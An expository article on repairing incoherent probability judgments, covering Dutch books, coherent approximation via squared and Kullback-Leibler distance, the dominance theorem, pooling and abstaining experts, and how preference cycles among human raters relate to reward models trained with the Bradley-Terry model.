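# Repairing incoherent probability judgments from forecasters and from human feedback raters

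## Incoherent judgments in forecasts and in preference labels

Probability judgments are incoherent when no single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.3 that it won't. Exactly one of the two must come true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but hers add up to 0.9. Comparisons can also be inconsistent. A rater, someone an AI developer pays or asks to judge its systems' outputs, might read three answers to the same question and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though no ranking of the answers fits all three choices.

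People who estimate the chances of related events often break the laws of probability, as Collins, Mandel and colleagues note in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. The abstract of *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* makes the same point about experts, and the abstract of *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* calls human judges "notoriously incoherent" about logically complex events. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list cycles like the rater's among the ways human choices depart from the standard model. Anyone who acts on the forecast, or trains a system on the rater's choices, must decide how to handle the inconsistency.

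### Events, outcomes and coherence

When someone gives probabilities for several events, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call each possible combination of those events happening or not happening an atom. The probabilities are coherent if each atom can be given a weight, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1, so that every event's stated probability equals the total weight of the atoms in which it happens.

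The forecaster's mistake is easy to see because her two events distinguish only two atoms. Contradictions can be harder to spot in larger sets of events. In a weather example adapted from *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024), someone thinks that tomorrow will be warm with probability 0.8, rainy with probability 0.7, and both warm and rainy with probability 0.4. Each number looks reasonable, and "both" is less likely than either part, as it should be. But the three events divide days into four kinds, and the stated numbers determine the weight of each: 0.4 for warm and rainy, 0.4 for warm only, 0.3 for rainy only, and −0.1 for neither, which is impossible for a probability.

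| Kind of day | How the stated numbers fix its weight | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | stated directly | 0.4 |
| Warm and dry | 0.8 − 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.7 − 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cold and dry | 1 − (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3) | −0.1 |

The first three weights add up to 1.1, so the weight on a cold, dry day would have to be −0.1. Probabilities can't be negative, so the set is incoherent. This is easy to miss because nobody asked for the probability of "warm or rainy", which the three weights put at 1.1.

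### Betting against an incoherent forecaster

An older way to expose the same fault is to treat each stated probability as a price at which the forecaster will either buy or sell a bet. A bettor pays her $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. One ticket must pay out, so she collects $90, pays $100 and loses $10 whatever happens. A set of bets at someone's own stated probabilities that loses them money in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book.

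If her probabilities had added up to more than 1, the bettor would have sold her the tickets. A supplement on Dutch books in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose degree of belief is 0.51 in both a statement and its negation, and who pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Dutch books against longer lists of events take more bets. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models for the chances that a stock's next return, measured in standard deviations, would fall in various ranges. In one case the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for the range from −1 to 1. The last figure should equal the sum of the other two but is 0.0334 higher. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes a profit of about 0.011 in every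 outcome.

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned in passing that a Dutch book could be made against anyone who violates the probability axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bruno de Finetti gave "coherent" its technical sense in 1937, applying it to degrees of belief against which no Dutch book is possible. He proved that, for any finite list of events, the stated probabilities agree with some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

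Because of that "if and only if", every incoherent set of answers has a Dutch book and no coherent set does, so a search for the best possible book settles whether a set is coherent. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of answers that passes this test will pass any other test of coherence on the same answers. This makes the search the most complete form of consistency check, a test of whether answers to logically related questions fit together. The search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization that computers solve quickly, and it doesn't require knowing which events came true. The result still depends on which questions are asked. Someone who passes on three events may fail when a fourth is added, and adding events can never lower the measured incoherence.

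The forecaster may never suffer this loss, because she can decline to bet or may never meet a bettor who notices the incoherence. A bettor who took the opposite side of every bet would hand her a sure gain. The encyclopedia entry concludes that the problem with incoherence cannot be that it will lead to losses. The sure loss is still a good way to measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar measure it by the profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. For the forecaster with 0.6 and 0.3, this is $10 on $200 of stakes, or 0.05. Every coherent pair of probabilities differs from hers by at least 0.05 on one of the two events.

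### From a rater's choices to a reward model

Developers of AI systems collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts this intuition at the core of the method. In a typical interface, the rater reads a conversation, sees two candidate replies and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others offer an eight-point scale without ties. Even when raters can express how strongly they prefer a reply, developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between the two before training. That choice is the preference label, so information about the strength of the preference is lost before any repair begins.

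The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team then used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to return a single score for a prompt and a reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning used the score as its reward and adjusted the AI system towards replies that scored highly, so the raters' choices affected the finished system only through these scores.

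What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The model assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. When one reply leads by one point, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose that reply and about 1.31 if the rater chose the other.

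In the formula, A is the more likely choice over B only if r(A) exceeds r(B). The rater's cycle therefore requires r(A) to exceed r(B), r(B) to exceed r(C), and r(C) to exceed r(A). But the three differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and no set of scores fits a preference cycle.

The Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to each preference, so it allows for some inconsistent labels. If three replies had equal scores and a rater labeled each pair independently, two of the eight possible patterns of labels would be cycles, so a cycle would turn up a quarter of the time. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence against the model. But the model cannot represent a steady cycle, in which a rater who compared the same pairs many times would choose A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not. Raheja and Pochhi trace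 such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy and B might beat C on clarity, while C beats A because it is half as long.

Economists call the counterpart to the Dutch book here a money pump. Someone with the rater's preferences who holds C would pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would then hold C again and have lost three cents.

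A preference dataset may contain no cycles because of how the labels were collected. A contractor who ranks four outputs cannot produce a cycle, because all six pairwise preferences come from a single ranking. InstructGPT's ranking format could therefore hide any contradictions its contractors would have shown if they had judged each pair separately.

### Contradiction, disagreement and inaccuracy

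The inconsistency described so far is within one person's judgments. Discussions of noisy judgments often conflate it with disagreement between people and with simple error, but a method that reduces one of these three problems may not reduce the others.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, gives an example of two experts who disagree and are also each incoherent. Amira and Benito are experts on influenza. Amira has a degree of belief of 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it will not, while Benito has 0.2 and 0.6. Each pair of numbers should add up to 1, but Amira's add up to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8. Either problem can occur alone. If one forecaster says 0.7 and 0.3 and another says 0.2 and 0.8, they disagree sharply, but each is coherent. Averaging their answers, a simple form of pooling, gives 0.45 and 0.55, which is also coherent.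 Averaging the answers of coherent people never creates incoherence if they have all answered the same questions.

Preferences are harder to pool coherently, because the majority can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. A cycle in pooled preference data therefore doesn't prove that any rater is inconsistent.

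Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The disagreements could come from labelers with stable but different tastes, or from labelers who would have contradicted themselves an hour later. Agreement rates only compare different people, so distinguishing these causes requires asking the same labeler the same question twice.

The inaccuracy of a forecast depends on what actually happens. It is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. A calculation in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) shows why the difference is squared. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a penalty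 of 0.24. Reporting 0.65 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.2425. If the score used the plain difference, the same exaggeration would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so forecasters could improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs.

A coherent forecaster can be less accurate than an incoherent one. If the event happens, the earlier forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.6, and its not happening 0.3, has squared errors of 0.16 and 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.125. A rival who said 0.1 and 0.9 was coherent but scores 0.81, which is worse. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent on every set of events but hopelessly inaccurate. Coherence and accuracy are still linked, since Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent forecast some coherent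 one scores better however events turn out. But that is a far weaker claim than that coherent people are accurate.

### Outcomes, and labels that never meet one

We can eventually check a forecast against the outcome. Once we know whether a pandemic started in 2019, for example, anyone can compute Brier scores for the original probabilities and for any repaired version of them, then compare the scores to see whether the repair made the forecasts worse.

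Most preference labels are never tested this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lambert adds that the chosen reply is often incorrect, because the rater only preferred it to the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong. The InstructGPT contractors also had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers who wrote them wanted.

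Some preference labels can be plainly right or wrong, much as forecasts can. In mathematics, a developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and a program can check whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. For ordinary requests, the nearest substitute is to measure how well a reward model predicts labels it has not seen. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. These figures measure agreement with raters, so if the raters share a tendency to favor confident nonsense, a reward model that has learned this tendency will score higher on the test.

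A repair that makes forecasts more consistent can be checked against outcomes, and rejected if it makes the forecasts less accurate. Most preference labels have no outcome to check against, so researchers can measure little besides consistency and agreement, and it is tempting to treat these as the goal.

### Four responses

In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed replacing incoherent probabilities with the closest coherent ones. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls their proposal the coherent approximation principle, and the replacement step is now often called coherentization. *On the reconciliation of probability assessments* (1979), by Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown, instead treats stated probabilities as imperfect measurements, from which an analyst uses Bayes' theorem to infer either the person's underlying coherent opinion or the probability of the event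 itself. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), and later Collins and colleagues use a person's incoherence as a clue to their reliability, and give more weight in the group average to people whose answers are more coherent. Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Rémi Munos and colleagues that Raheja and Pochhi describe, keeps cyclic preferences. It drops the single score for each reply, works directly with the preference between each pair of replies, and treats training as a game between two players, each trying to produce the reply that raters would prefer.

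## Replacing forecasts with the nearest coherent set

When an analyst asks a panel of experts for probabilities, usually some experts contradict themselves, most contradict one another, and few answer exactly the same questions. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed the coherent approximation principle as a way to turn these estimates into one coherent set that best represents the group's expertise.

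Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, write the principle as an optimization problem. Call the stated probabilities s1, s2, …, sn, counting every answer from every judge. The task is to find coherent probabilities p1, p2, …, pn that make this sum as small as possible:

(p1 − s1)² + (p2 − s2)² + … + (pn − sn)²

When two judges answer the same question, each answer has its own term in the sum, but the two p's must be equal to be coherent. One calculation therefore resolves both the disagreements between judges and the contradictions among each judge's own answers. An analyst can also weight each judge's terms, for example by giving more weight to more coherent judges.

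The method doesn't require outcomes, track records or a theory of how the experts went wrong. If every judge is coherent and has answered every question, it returns the ordinary average, so it differs from averaging only where averaging fails. One incoherent judge can be enough to make it fail. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a judge called Chris gives an event q a probability of 0 and "p and q" a probability of 0.6. The other two judges are coherent, but the average of all three still gives "p and q" a higher probability (0.27) than q (0.10).

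The analyst could avoid incoherent forecasts by asking only about logically unrelated events, but she would lose some of what the experts know. A specialist on terrorism may know something about both the chance of an attack on one city and the chance of an attack on any city. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set lets the analyst ask both questions. The best reason to use this method is its mathematical guarantee about accuracy.

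### Three numbers moved onto a triangle

In an election with several candidates and one winner, a forecaster might give candidate A a probability of 0.4, candidate B 0.3, and "A or B" 0.9. The last number should equal the sum of the other two, but it is 0.2 too high.

These three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Only three results are possible, and each is also a point in the cube: (1, 0, 1) if A wins, (0, 1, 1) if B wins and (0, 0, 0) if someone else wins. A coherent forecast is a weighted average of these points, with the probabilities of the three results as the weights. The coherent forecasts therefore fill the triangle whose corners are those points. For a longer list of events, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in more dimensions, with one corner for each possible pattern of outcomes.

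The forecaster's point lies off the triangle of coherent forecasts. The shortest path back is at right angles to the triangle, which splits the discrepancy of 0.2 equally among the three answers, so each changes by about 0.067. A rises from 0.4 to 0.467, B rises from 0.3 to 0.367, and "A or B" falls from 0.9 to 0.833.

| Winner | Summed squared error before | Summed squared error after | Squared error on B before | Squared error on B after |
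|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4600 | 0.4467 | 0.0900 | 0.1344 |
| B | 0.6600 | 0.6467 | 0.4900 | 0.4011 |
| Somebody else | 1.0600 | 1.0467 | 0.0900 | 0.1344 |

The summed squared error falls by 0.0133 whoever wins, which by Pythagoras's theorem is the squared length of the move. This guarantee doesn't extend to someone who only cares about B. If A wins, the repair has raised the probability of B when B lost, and the squared error on B goes up by half.

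The gain can also differ between outcomes. In the earlier weather example, the forecasts were 0.8 for warm, 0.7 for rainy and 0.4 for both, which gave a cold, dry day a weight of −0.1. The nearest coherent set is 0.767, 0.667 and 0.433, which raises that weight to zero. The summed error falls by 0.07 on a cold, dry day and by 0.0033 on the other three kinds of day. The smallest gain is again the squared distance between the original and repaired forecasts.

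### The dominance theorem

Both repairs are instances of a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which states that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty under every outcome. If a forecast is already coherent, no other forecast scores at least as well under every outcome. Bruno de Finetti had proved the result for squared error, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe.

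The proof turns penalties into distances. Every such rule comes from a strictly convex function φ, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. Draw the tangent to the graph at the forecast x, and measure how far the graph lies above that tangent at another point y. The height of the gap is the Bregman divergence:

d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

If φ(x) = x², the gap is (y − x)². For any proper rule, the penalty for a forecast equals the divergence from the outcome to the forecast, summed over the events, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. A change to the forecast therefore lowers the penalty under every outcome exactly when it moves the forecast closer to every corner of the polytope.

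Now let f be the incoherent forecast and g the point of the polytope nearest to it. With squared distance, pick any corner y and look at the triangle formed by f, g and y. The angle at g must be at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards y would bring the forecast closer to f, and g would not have been the nearest point. The side opposite that angle, from f to y, is therefore the longest, so g is closer to y than f was. The same holds for the other Bregman divergences, where the inequality reads

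d(y, g) ≤ d(y, f) − d(g, f)

The penalty falls by at least d(g, f), the distance of the move, whichever corner turns out to be the truth.

Under a proper rule, no other forecast can do at least as well as a coherent one under every outcome. By the rule's definition, a coherent forecaster expects, by her own probabilities, a lower penalty from her own numbers than from any others. If a rival forecast did at least as well under every outcome, she would have to expect a penalty from it no higher than her own, which contradicts the definition.

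The repair can fail if the scoring rule is not proper. If the election forecaster's penalty were the absolute difference between each probability and the outcome, which is not a proper rule, the repair would raise her total penalty by 0.067 whoever won. No other coherent forecast would lower her penalty under every outcome either, because it would have to give A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.4 but the two together less than 0.8, which is impossible.

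According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the theorem assumes that the score is additive over events, continuous, and strictly proper. Predd and colleagues left open whether the result holds without continuity. If the score is proper but not strictly proper, so that honesty may only tie for the best expected score, they can still find a coherent forecast that never scores worse than the incoherent one. But it may never score better, as when a rule gives everybody a penalty of zero.

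The theorem also doesn't determine a unique repair. Suppose event E can happen only if event F does, and a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast by squared distance is 0.75 for both, and it has a lower penalty than the original under every outcome. So does the forecast that Predd and colleagues use, 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F. If both events happen, the penalty is 0.125 for the first repair and 0.17 for the second. If only F happens, it is 0.625 for the first and 0.37 for the second. Choosing between them requires knowledge about E and F that the theorem doesn't provide. The reason to prefer the nearest set is that it changes the forecaster's stated opinion least.

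The guaranteed gain also depends on how incoherent the forecast was, so a badly informed forecaster who is nearly coherent will gain almost nothing.

### Squared distance or Kullback-Leibler divergence

The nearest coherent set depends on how one measures distance. Pettigrew compares squared distance with the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence from a set of probabilities p to a set s is the sum of p·ln(p/s) − p + s over the events. It is the Bregman divergence generated by φ(x) = x·ln(x) − x.

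Amira, one of Pettigrew's two influenza experts, gave a probability of 0.5 to a pandemic starting in 2019 and 0.1 to one not starting then. These sum to 0.6 instead of 1. Minimizing squared distance adds half of the missing 0.4 to each probability, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing Kullback-Leibler divergence divides each by 0.6, giving 0.83 and 0.17. Benito, the other expert, gave 0.2 and 0.6, which become 0.3 and 0.7 under squared distance and 0.25 and 0.75 under Kullback-Leibler divergence.

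The first method, squared distance, preserves the difference between the two answers, while the second preserves their ratio. Since Amira thought a pandemic five times as likely as no pandemic, keeping the ratio leaves her more confident. When the stated numbers add up to more than 1, squared distance gives the more extreme result instead.

The choice also determines which score Amira can be sure of improving. The Kullback-Leibler penalty in the table is the divergence from the outcome to the forecast.

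| Amira's probabilities | Squared penalty, pandemic | Squared penalty, no pandemic | Kullback-Leibler penalty, pandemic | Kullback-Leibler penalty, no pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 (stated) | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.90 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 1.79 |

Each repair is guaranteed to lower Amira's penalty only under its own score, whether or not a pandemic starts. If no pandemic starts, the Kullback-Leibler repair raises her squared penalty from 1.06 to 1.39, and if one does start, the squared-distance repair raises her Kullback-Leibler penalty from 0.29 to 0.36. Any claim that a repair will improve accuracy therefore has to name the score, and an analyst who will be judged by Brier scores should use squared distance.

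The direction of the divergence also matters, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to s generally differs from the divergence from s to p. Both directions give the same repair for an event and its negation, but the repairs can differ for other lists of events. Pettigrew points out that the guarantee holds only when the repair minimizes the divergence from the coherent set to the stated one.

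Some arguments for and against squared distance don't depend on a choice of score. Squared distance is the only symmetric Bregman divergence, and Pettigrew has argued elsewhere that distance between opinions ought to be symmetric. But squared distance handles new evidence badly. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the favorite drops out. The standard rule, conditionalization, scales the other two up to 0.75 and 0.25, and so does minimizing Kullback-Leibler divergence. The nearest set by squared distance is 0.6 and 0.4, which quadruples the outsider's chances while only doubling the stronger candidate's. There is no obvious reason why the favorite's withdrawal should help the outsider so much.

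That example involves learning something new rather than repairing a slip, so it doesn't settle the matter for coherentization, but it does show that "smallest change" has no single meaning.

### Repairing before or after pooling

With a panel, the analyst can repair each expert's probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and repair the result. Pettigrew asks when the order makes no difference. In this example, Amira has a weight of 0.4 and Benito has 0.6. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of their probabilities. Geometric pooling raises each probability to the power of its expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that they add up to 1. The resulting probabilities of a pandemic are shown below.

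| Pooling | Distance used in the repair | Repair, then pool | Pool, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Kullback-Leibler | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric | Squared | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| Geometric | Kullback-Leibler | 0.496 | 0.496 |

Repairing and pooling give the same result in either order when squared distance is paired with linear pooling, or Kullback-Leibler divergence with geometric pooling. With these pairings, doing both in one step, by finding the coherent set with the smallest weighted total distance to the experts' forecasts, also gives that result. Pettigrew proves that, among additive Bregman divergences measured from the coherent set, only squared distance gives this agreement with linear pooling and only Kullback-Leibler divergence gives it with geometric pooling.

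If two procedures give different answers and nothing favors either, an analyst cannot justify a decision that depends on which one she used. Pettigrew calls this a "no dilemmas" argument and treats it as a supplement to other arguments. Someone who already has reason to average linearly gains a reason to repair by squared distance, and vice versa. The argument does not apply to someone who has a principled reason to repair before averaging.

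Even with squared distance and linear pooling, the order of repairing and averaging can matter when there are more than two possibilities, because shifting every answer by the same amount can push one of them below zero. Suppose one expert gives three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and a second gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first expert's numbers add up to 1.5, and taking a sixth off each would make the last one negative, so her nearest coherent set is 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With equal weights, repairing and then averaging gives 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4, while averaging and then repairing gives 0.417, 0.267 and 0.317.

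Kullback-Leibler divergence has a problem of its own when the questions overlap. Two more of Pettigrew's experts, Carmen and Donal, give probabilities for a pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in either year. Carmen says 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and Donal says 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. Both are coherent. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.7 for "either year" whether one averages that answer directly, adds the averages for the two years, or minimizes total squared distance. Geometric pooling of the first three answers, followed by addition, gives 0.743, but minimizing total Kullback-Leibler divergence over all four answers gives 0.728. Including the fourth answer changes the result even though, for coherent experts, it follows from the other three. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to prefer squared distance with linear pooling. That seems right for an analyst who needs one answer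 from a panel and expects it to be judged by Brier score.

### Judges who skip questions

Experts often decline to answer questions outside their field. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, published in 2008, treats this as the second weakness of linear averaging, which requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Missing answers can make the average incoherent even when every expert is coherent. In a second example from Predd and colleagues, Alice answers about p and q, Bob about p and "p and q", and Chris about q and "p and q". Each is coherent, but averaging the available answers gives q a probability of 0.10 and "p and q" a probability of 0.20, which is impossible because "p and q" cannot be more likely than q.

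The coherent approximation principle leaves out the terms for any probabilities a forecaster doesn't give, but *Aggregating abstaining experts* shows that this isn't neutral. Amira gives three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Benito gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and leaves out the third, though coherence commits him to 0.2. If he states that 0.2, the principle returns the average of the two forecasts, which is 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. If he doesn't, it returns 0.2625, 0.6125 and 0.125. Benito has less influence on the third probability when he leaves it out, even though his other two forecasts already imply it.

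Dividing each expert's distance by the number of questions answered doesn't fix this. It gives 0.253, 0.613 and 0.133. The post proposes replacing each partial forecast with the set of all coherent ways to complete it, and measuring distance to that set as the average of the distances to its nearest and farthest members. Benito then counts the same whether or not he answers. An expert who gives a probability of 0.5 for the first outcome and leaves the other two blank counts as if she had split the rest evenly between them. But someone who abstains because she knows nothing about those two outcomes may not want to be recorded as thinking them equally likely.

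### What happened on real forecasts

The earliest test, reported in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (Osherson, Lane and colleagues, 2001), asked undergraduates for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently. For each student, the researchers searched for the coherent distribution nearest to the stated chances and found close approximations. The repaired estimates were reliably more accurate than the originals by a quadratic score.

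If the distance is squared distance and the score is squared error, the exact repair cannot make the score worse, whatever the weather turns out to be. In that case, the last finding is informative only about the size of the gain.

A better test comes from five panels that Predd and colleagues reanalyzed. MBA students forecast share prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners forecast local property prices and pollution. Each judge assessed 34 events, 10 simple and 24 that combined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes with a "not". Besides the Brier score, Predd and colleagues measured "slope" (higher is better), which is the average probability that judges gave to events that happened minus the average for events that did not.

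| Panel (judges) | Brier score: stated | Each judge repaired | Panel repaired together | Slope: stated | Each judge repaired | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (47) | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.245 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| Economy (31) | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| Basketball, game 1 (29) | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.188 | 0.140 | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Basketball, game 2 (36) | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.150 |
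| Houston housing (17) | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.220 | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.202 |

Repairing each judge had to lower the Brier scores, by the same mathematics as before, but it could have lowered the slopes too. In the election example, repair lowers the slope from 0.35 to 0.28 if A wins, and from 0.20 to 0.13 if B wins. Yet repairing each judge separately raised the average slope in all five panels. Pulling overconfident answers towards 0.5 can't explain this rise, because although it would improve many Brier scores, it always shrinks a positive slope. The judges' answers to related questions seem to have held information about one another. This is the best evidence in the early work that coherentization does more than its theorem guarantees, though it rests on panel averages reported without margins of error.

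Individual repair improved the forecasts of shares and housing, but their Brier scores were still worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 to everything. Repairing each panel together improved only modestly on simple averaging, except for shares, where the Brier score was 0.245 instead of 0.286. In the other four panels, the difference was 0.015 or less. Repairing each panel together also gave lower slopes than repairing judges one by one in every panel except shares.

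### The cost of finding the nearest set

For a handful of events, ordinary optimization software finds the nearest coherent set quickly. The problem gets harder as the number of simple events grows, because n events can combine in 2ⁿ ways and each combination needs its own weight. The share panel had 30 simple events, so it would need more than a billion weights. A general shortcut is unlikely, because checking coherence is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, a standard example of a problem with no known fast general method.

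Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and gradually becomes more selective about which to keep. It took hours on a reasonably sized panel. Predd and colleagues split the problem into groups of at most three events, such as p, q and "p and q". Their algorithm makes one group coherent by the smallest possible change, moves to the next, and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. The total squared error never rises from one pass to the next, whatever the outcomes. The algorithm needed no more than ten passes, and it processed the share panel's 1,598 distinct events in about ten seconds on a 1 GHz desktop computer.

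This method is faster, but it can make every group coherent while leaving the whole set incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events a probability of 0.5 and gives each pair no chance of happening together. Any two of the events, with their conjunction, form a coherent group. But the probabilities of three mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.5. Cycling through the groups also leads to a set that passes all the group checks, but not necessarily to the nearest one.

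On the share forecasts, the fast approximation was almost as accurate as exact optimization. When each judge's forecasts were repaired separately, the Brier score was 0.273 with the fast method, 0.272 with exact optimization and 0.276 with simulated annealing. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* later extended the approach to large groups of forecasters, with weights for credibility.

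### Conditional probabilities

Experts often find it natural to say how likely A is if B happens, but when forecasts include these conditional probabilities, the coherent set is no longer a polytope. Coherence requires the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B. Because both numbers in that product can be adjusted, the constraint defines a curved surface instead of a flat one.

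When experts also judge conditional probabilities, averaging their coherent judgments can produce an incoherent set, even if they answered the same questions. Suppose one expert gives B 0.2, A given B 0.9, and "A and B" 0.18, while another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08 respectively. Both are coherent. Their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.13, but coherence would require the probability of "A and B" to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

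The accuracy guarantee can also fail when the judgments include a conditional probability, because the dominance theorem covers lists of events and "A given B" is not an event. Suppose someone gives B 0.5, A given B 0.6, and "A and B" 0.2, when coherence would require 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The nearest coherent numbers by squared distance are about 0.46, 0.57 and 0.26. It makes sense to score the conditional answer only if B happens, since otherwise there is no outcome to compare it with. If B then happens without A, the total squared-error penalty rises from 0.65 for the original numbers to 0.68 for the coherent ones.

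One solution is to hold the stated conditional probability fixed. If the probability of A given B must be 0.6, then the probability of "A and B" must be 0.6 times the probability of B, and the distributions that satisfy this equation form a flat slice of the set of all possible distributions. Jones (2011), in *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, calls such a slice a linear family and uses it to combine conditional and unconditional answers in a more general version of the principle. But holding the conditional fixed means trusting it completely. In the example, the person might have been right about B and about "A and B", in which case the 0.6 should have been 0.4.

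### What the repaired numbers leave out

That last difficulty exists for ordinary probabilities too. The election forecaster gave 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.9 for "A or B". Raising A to 0.6, raising B to 0.5, or lowering "A or B" to 0.7 would make her answers coherent, but the numbers don't show which answer was wrong. Squared distance divides the correction equally among all three, which is a convention. It makes sense if every answer had the same kind of random error, an assumption under which least squares is a special case of Bayesian reconciliation.

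Suppose instead that she meant 0.7 and typed 0.9. The repair brings the set closer overall to what she meant, reducing the summed squared difference from 0.040 to 0.027. But it also changes the 0.4 and the 0.3, which were exactly what she intended. Asking her would have taken a minute and could have corrected the 0.9 without changing the other two.

The cause of the contradiction also matters. Pettigrew notes that people may be incoherent because the calculations are too hard, because coherence isn't worth the effort, or because they considered each question alone and didn't notice the connection. An analyst who knew the cause might correct one answer, ask the question again, or throw out the whole set, whereas coherentization accepts every answer and repairs the set. Jones lists outright rejection among the options for a decision maker with conflicting assessments, and gives poor internal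 consistency as one possible reason for it.

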